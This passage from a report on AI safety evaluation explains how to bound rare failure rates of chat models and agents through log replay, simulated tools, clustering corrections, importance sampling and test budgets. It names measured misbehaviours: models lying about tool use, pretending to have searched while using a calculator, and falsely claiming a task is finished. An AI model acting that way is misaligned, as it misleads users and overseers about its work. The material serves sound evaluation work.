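| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

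The forecast for lying about tools is impressive, since the rate had tripled. The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched. It was too low by a factor of 21. The nine largest errors among the 20 behaviours were all underestimates, so anyone using these forecasts to approve a release would need a generous safety margin.

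The simulation gave a better forecast for 11 of the 20 behaviours than assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave exactly like GPT-5.2, but that assumption did slightly better on the average score the team had chosen in advance. Many rates had barely changed, and the simulation has errors even when nothing changes. Among behaviours whose rates had changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the simulation was more accurate for 8 of 11.

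### How much of the error comes from feedback

Williams and colleagues separated two sources of error by also having GPT-5.4 continue conversations from its own release. The difference between those simulated replies and its real ones shows how unrealistic the simulation is, for instance in how it handles tools. The difference between its simulated replies in GPT-5.2's conversations and in its own shows the effect of changing the contexts.

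Most of the largest errors came from the unrealistic simulation. Changing only the contexts shifted a rate by at most a factor of about 2.5, about half the fivefold gap in the drift example. The team also simulated several turns in early experiments and found no meaningful improvement. Both results suggest feedback has only a modest effect on average failure rates in ordinary ChatGPT use.

The published figures combine conversations of all lengths, so they don't show that feedback is weak in long ones. If the conversations in the drift example lasted three turns instead of 20, replay would be wrong by a factor of only 1.8, even though the new model still causes drift ten times as often. A study of mostly short conversations could find small errors for the same reason. Breaking the error down by turn number would show whether it grows over a conversation. The four models were also closely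 related, so users had less reason to change how they used ChatGPT than they would after a major new product.

The factor of 2.5 also includes the effects of everything else that changed between the two periods, such as the season, the news and what users wanted. These could have added to the effect of the model's replies or partly cancelled it. Misbehaviour rates often varied more from week to week during a single release than between one release and the next. This suggests that using recent logs matters, although changes to the instructions OpenAI gives its models confuse the comparison. Even with perfect logs, the method measures only behaviour common enough to appear in the sample, and OpenAI puts the limit at about one message in 200,000.

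### Simulated tools

Replaying an agent's work is harder than replaying a chat because the new model's commands need results. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore used another language model to simulate the tools. They tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, with GPT-5.5 taking over from GPT-5.4.

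The simulator could consult the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool calls and results, and read-only versions of network services. To measure realism, the team showed a model one real and one simulated ending to the same session and asked which was real. The model picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% when it had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

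That result shows that one judge, which the team had tuned the simulator against over eight rounds, could not tell the endings apart. It doesn't show that failures are as common in the simulated sessions as in real ones. Better evidence comes from simulating GPT-5.4 in its own sessions, which gave misbehaviour rates close to the real ones. That check doesn't test a change of model, and the study doesn't compare its forecast rates for GPT-5.5 with that model's behaviour after release.

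In agent work, the last turn can include many tool calls, and the new model makes all of them. The simulation therefore captures feedback within that turn, as far as the simulated tools are accurate. The old model still determines everything before that turn. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that access to the original session helps less when the new model takes a substantially different path.

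Gonuguntla's experiment suggests that a new model often takes a different path from the logged one. In about 900 runs on software repair tasks, a coding agent completed 30% or 70% of its run. The program then restored the agent's files from that point and let a different model continue, or the same model as a control. When the switch came at 30%, the new model's first command differed from the logged one in 74% to 77% of cases, compared with 6% to 35% in the controls. Only 3% to 8% of the remaining logged steps came before the first difference, so a replay would have judged almost all the later steps in situations that never arose. When the switch came at 70%, 34% to 39% of the remaining steps came before the first difference.

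These figures overstate the practical difference, because commands that do the same thing count as different if their text differs. The models were also small, with 4 and 14 billion parameters, and solved at most 3% of the tasks. Replay was wrong in all five cases that tested whether it could predict success, missing three successes and predicting two that didn't happen. Five cases are too few to estimate how often replay is wrong, and none concerned safety.

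### The test on public conversations

Outside researchers have no access to OpenAI's logs. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) repeated the simulation with about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the replies, so the contexts differ from today's much more than they would between successive GPT-5 releases. The predictions were still off by only about a factor of three on average.

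This result is only weak evidence that the model behind the earlier replies hardly matters, because about 67% of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and so at most one earlier reply from the old model. The test is much more informative about changes in what users ask than about how a conversation develops.

For the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely connected with agents, such as lying about tools and falsely claiming to have finished a task, the errors in estimates from WildChat were about 37 times as large as for the rest. This is probably because the old chats rarely involve tools, so the larger errors can't be attributed to feedback either.

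For ordinary chat, replaying recent logs gives useful estimates of how often common failures occur, usually within a factor of two or three, and feedback seems to account for little of the error. There is much less reason to rely on replay for agents, because their paths quickly diverge from the logs and they change files, websites and other shared systems that later steps depend on. To estimate a failure rate for long agent runs, a developer has to run the new model from the start in an environment that responds to what it does.

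## How much evidence each unit requires

By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that at most 0.1% of units fail takes about 3,000 sampled units with no failures, whichever unit the tester chooses. The cost of each sample ranges from a few cents to hundreds of dollars, depending on the unit.

Single requests are cheap to test. Broadwater estimates that 3,000 of them use 5.4 million tokens, including the judge's. *CLASHarness* (2026), a benchmark for agents that share a computer, lists OpenAI's published prices for its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, as $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Even if every token were charged at the output price, the test would cost $270. A model that reasons at length before answering would write more tokens and cost somewhat more.

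Conversations cost more per turn because the software resends the history with each turn. Suppose a conversation has 20 turns, with 100 tokens in each user message and 400 in each reply. The model reads 97,000 tokens and writes 8,000 in total, which costs $1.37 at the same prices. Three thousand conversations cost about $4,100, before the tester pays for a simulated user and a judge.

For accounts, the main constraint is time. A claim about a month of use requires 3,000 users and a full month, during which the provider must leave the model unchanged.

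### The price of a long episode

*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the cost of running 15 models on 77 tasks, such as repairing a faulty climate-data pipeline, with a limit of three hours per run. It estimates the costs from token counts and list prices. The last column multiplies these estimates by 3,000.

| Model | Cost per run | Cost of 3,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
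| Hunyuan hy4 | $3.71 | $11,000 |
| Average of all 15 | $48.41 | $145,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $67.60 | $203,000 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $397.16 | $1.19 million |

These tasks measure ability, so their costs are only a guide to the cost of a safety test of similar length. The figures are also too high for a tester who gets a discount on text the provider has already processed. *CLASHarness* gives the discounted price for GPT-6 Astra as $1 per million input tokens and estimates that 62% of its own input tokens would qualify. If the same share qualified in Li and colleagues' tasks, 3,000 runs would cost about $530,000.

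An episode's cost grows faster than its length because each step sends a longer history. Across the benchmark, the first hour accounted for 18% of spending and the third for 51%. Testing three-hour episodes would therefore cost more than five times as much as stopping each one after an hour.

Shorter episodes are much cheaper. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran 21,730 episodes across nine models and nine benchmarks for about $40,000, or under $2 each. By contrast, Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) estimates that it costs about $9,500 for one agent to attempt the 20 research papers in PaperBench, or about $475 per episode.

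All these budgets are based on zero failures, which is optimistic even for a good agent. If the true failure rate is 0.05%, half the claimed ceiling, the chance of seeing no failures in 3,000 runs is 22%. A single failure raises the ceiling to 0.16%. The tester can't then add runs until the ceiling falls, because the standard calculation requires a sample size fixed in advance. A plan that allows one failure needs about 4,700 runs to support the 0.1% ceiling, which would cost nearly $1.9 million for GPT-6 Astra at list prices.

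Benchmark designers have found ways to save money, but these don't help put a ceiling on a failure rate. According to Hugging Face, researchers have cut some single-answer benchmarks by a factor of 100 to 200, and agent benchmarks by a factor of 2 to 3.5, while keeping nearly the same ranking of models. A few well-chosen tasks can be enough to rank models, but the ceiling depends on the number of draws. Choosing tasks of medium difficulty also changes the reference distribution.

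### Why turns from one conversation are not separate evidence

Testing 150 conversations of 20 turns gives less evidence than testing 3,000 separate conversations, because turns in one conversation tend to go well or badly together. In 1965 the statistician Leslie Kish gave a formula for how much precision a survey loses to this kind of grouping, and it applies here too.

Suppose the tester scores each of m turns as 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Each score has variance σ², and any two scores from the same conversation have correlation ρ. The variance of their total is m variances plus m(m − 1) covariances:

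mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ² = mσ² × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

If the turns were independent, the variance would be only mσ². The factor in brackets is the *design effect*, and dividing the number of turns by it gives the number of independent turns that would be equally informative. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) describes ρ as the share of the total variance that lies between groups, which here are conversations.

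With 1,000 conversations of 20 turns each and a correlation of ρ = 0.5 between turns in the same conversation, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.5 = 10.5. The 20,000 turns give about as much information about the average as 1,900 independent turns would, so its confidence interval is about 3.2 times as wide as it would be if all 20,000 were independent.

| ρ | Design effect | What 20,000 turns are worth |
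|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 20,000 |
| 0.1 | 2.9 | 6,900 |
| 0.5 | 10.5 | 1,900 |
| 1 | 20 | 1,000 |

Longer conversations add little evidence, because one conversation never provides more evidence than 1/ρ independent turns, where ρ is the correlation between turns in the same conversation. At ρ = 0.5, a conversation of 1,000 turns provides less evidence than two independent turns.

A moderate correlation can greatly reduce the effective sample size. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models mention in their answers, collected 2,400 answers, 20 for each prompt. The measured ρ was 0.258, which gives a design effect of 5.9, so the 2,400 answers provided only as much evidence as about 407 independent ones. The value of ρ for harmful replies within a conversation could be very different.

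The design effect describes the spread of an average, so it gives only a rough answer for records with no failures. Kaur instead recommends a beta-binomial model, which draws each conversation's failure rate from a beta distribution. For 1,000 failure-free conversations of 20 turns each, the choice of method changes the upper bound on the failure rate per turn by a factor of 20.

| How the tester counts | 95% ceiling per turn |
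|---|---|
| 20,000 independent turns | 0.015% |
| Beta-binomial model with ρ = 0.5 | 0.083% |
| 1,905 effective turns, from the design effect | 0.16% |
| 1,000 conversations, with no assumption about ρ | 0.30% |

The last ceiling holds for turns because the share of turns that fail can't exceed the share of conversations with a failed turn. It is also the only one of the four that a tester can justify using only a test with no failures, because every score is then zero and the data contain no information about ρ. Kaur's reporting template accepts an upper limit on ρ in place of an estimate, but without outside evidence that limit is 1, so the tester has to count conversations instead of turns.

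When there are failures, a tester can correct for clustering without estimating ρ. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) sets out a formula that Miller proposed for model evaluations:

clustered error = √[SE² + (1/n²) × Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)],

where SE is the ordinary standard error, n the number of scores, s̄ their average, and the sum covers every ordered pair of different scores in the same group.

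This formula works poorly when failures are rare. In the log from the start of this report, 20 of 50,000 responses were bad, and all 20 came from two accounts. The ordinary standard error of the 0.04% rate is 0.009 percentage points. If the two accounts had ten bad responses each, grouping by account raises it to 0.028, and the usual 95% interval then extends below zero. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites a rule of thumb that such corrections need at least about 50 groups. The log meets it with 1,000 accounts, but only two of them had any failures.

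Repeated agent runs raise the same problem. Three thousand runs on Li and colleagues' 77 tasks would mean about 39 runs per task. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) gives a formula that treats repeated runs of a task as one group. By that formula, the 3,000 runs are worth about 150 independent runs at ρ = 0.5. The tester would spend $1.19 million and get a ceiling of roughly 2%.

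This correction is necessary if the claim covers other tasks of the same general kind, which is usually what a customer wants to know about. If the claim covers only tasks drawn at random from those 77, the runs are independent, so no correction is needed and the ceiling is 0.1%.

### What providers can link

Logs of real use offer far more units than any test budget could cover, but only if the provider can tell which requests belong together. Anthropic could not do this for its public API, through which other companies' software calls its models, so its 2026 study of agent autonomy sampled individual tool calls. A provider could try to match requests whose histories overlap, but this would fail when an agent summarises its history or hands work to a helper.

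Anthropic can link requests in Claude Code, its own coding agent, and follow a workflow from start to finish. Its API data cover thousands of customers but don't link requests into sessions. Because Claude Code is used overwhelmingly for programming, its failure rate per session would be weak evidence of how often agents fail in medicine or finance.

A later Anthropic report analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people. If a judge found no failures in that many independent sessions, the ceiling on the failure rate would be 0.00075%. No laboratory could afford to run enough long test episodes to match that. The data are weaker evidence about accounts. The sample averages 1.7 sessions per person, but users average 20 hours a week with the tool, so it probably contains only part of what most people did.

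Privacy rules limit what a provider can count even when it can link requests. Anthropic's researchers couldn't manually inspect the data behind the autonomy study, so they relied on Claude to classify it. Their software also dropped any group of similar actions that came from too few customers. This filter protects individuals and does little harm to a study of common uses, but it would hide a dangerous failure that affected only three customers. The researchers also couldn't always tell real use from a security test.

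Outside testers can search published logs for new kinds of failure without paying to repeat the runs. Kapoor and colleagues shared all of their logs, and their automated search of some of them found agents that used the wrong credit card when booking flights. But with about 2,400 runs per model, the lowest possible ceiling on one model's failure rate is about 0.12%, even if a search finds no failures, and the runs repeat a limited set of tasks.

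### Sampling rare failures directly

Testers can also save money by making failures more common during the test and correcting for it afterwards. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) alter a model's internal activations so that it produces harmful replies more often. They then correct for this with importance sampling, the weighting method that testers can also apply to an old model's logs.

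Suppose the original model gives a harmful reply once in 100,000 attempts and the altered one gives it once in ten. Ten thousand samples from the original would probably contain no harmful replies, while the same number from the altered model would contain about 1,000, with an average weight of 1/10,000. The weights of those replies add up to about 0.1, and dividing by the 10,000 samples gives the original model's rate of one in 100,000.

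The correction works only if the altered model produces every kind of harmful reply that the original does. Any kind it never produces is missing from the total, which makes the estimate too low. In *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) tested how closely such methods match the original model's rare behaviour. They drew a billion short responses from a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, and labelled them for simple behaviours such as swearing, with probabilities from one in ten to one in 100,000. When asked what "get sandbagged" means, the original model occasionally swore in the middle of a normal explanation, while one altered version swore in near-gibberish.

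No method both needed few model calls and closely matched the original model's behaviour. Those that used a special prompt or altered activations stopped improving after about 100,000 calls. Training a copy of the model on genuine examples matched their accuracy after about a million calls, but when the behaviour has a probability of one in 100,000, finding each genuine example takes 100,000 attempts on average. The closer a method came to the original's behaviour, the more accurately it estimated the probability.

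Most of these tests capped responses at 50 tokens. All the methods did worse in two tests that allowed up to 2,048 tokens, partly because small mismatches add up from token to token. An agent episode is usually far longer, and tool results and other people also influence it. Xun and colleagues point out that their definition could cover a model talking to a simulated user, but they tested only single responses to fixed prompts.

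Multilevel splitting estimates the probability of a rare event in stages. The tester scores many samples by how close they come to failure, keeps the closest tenth, generates new samples like those, and repeats. Five stages reach an event with probability one in 100,000. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) applies this to a language model's internal activations. In its ideal form, the method's estimates are correct on average, but this version samples from a fitted approximation of the activations, so its estimates are only as accurate as that approximation. The method also needs a score for near misses, and Xun and colleagues note that many agent failures have no obvious one, because an agent either tries to hack a website or doesn't.

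Kaur suggests spending the money on fewer, more revealing trials. Suppose a skilled attack campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. One failed campaign then divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. If an unsafe model fails on one prompt in 1,000 and a safe one on half as many, a model would have to pass about 4,400 fixed prompts without a failure to provide the same evidence. The campaign counts as one trial however many messages it contains, because each message depends on the last. But the tester needs a model known to be unsafe to measure the 90%, and the result doesn't limit the failure rate in ordinary use.

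None of these methods yet gives an upper bound for whole agent episodes. Like Jones and colleagues' forecasts for single queries, they can help testers find where the danger lies, but a tester who needs an upper bound in the standard form still has to run the episodes.

### Reporting one log at several units

Once a provider has collected the evidence, it can report it so that readers can use it for more than one unit. Kaur gives Anthropic's documentation for Claude 2 as an example where this didn't happen. It reported four harmful cases among 328 prompts, with five responses sampled for each prompt. If a prompt counted as harmful when at least one response was, between 4 and 20 of the 1,640 responses were harmful. The published figures don't give the exact number, so readers can't calculate the rate per response, which is the unit users receive.

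A fuller report could contain figures like the following, which are invented. In one month, 1,000 accounts hold 5,000 conversations with 50,000 responses. A judge finds 20 bad responses in 12 conversations from 8 accounts. The provider also breaks the conversations down by length.

| Turns in the conversation | Conversations | Responses | Bad responses | Failed conversations | Failure rate per conversation | 95% ceiling |
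|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 3,600 | 12,000 | 2 | 2 | 0.06% | 0.17% |
| 6–25 | 1,000 | 14,000 | 3 | 3 | 0.30% | 0.77% |
| Over 25 | 400 | 24,000 | 15 | 7 | 1.75% | 3.3% |
| All | 5,000 | 50,000 | 20 | 12 | 0.24% | 0.39% |

A reader can reweight these rates for a different service. If 40% of its conversations are short, 30% medium and 30% long, the expected failure rate is 0.64% rather than 0.24%. This assumes that conversations of the same length are equally risky in both services. The overall rate per response, 0.04%, is not enough for this calculation.

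Converting to accounts also requires knowing how the failures are distributed among them. If six accounts had one failed conversation each and two had three each, the failure rate per account would be 0.8%, with a ceiling of 1.4%. Half the failed conversations would then come from two accounts, so conversations from the same account are probably not independent, and the ceilings in the table, which assume independence, are probably too low.

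The measured failure rate for long conversations is 1.75%, but the ceiling is 3.3% because the provider judged only 400 of them. Judging more long conversations would bring the ceiling closer to the true rate, but the provider would also have to publish each length's true share of traffic. Otherwise, a reader who pooled the results would overestimate the overall failure rate.
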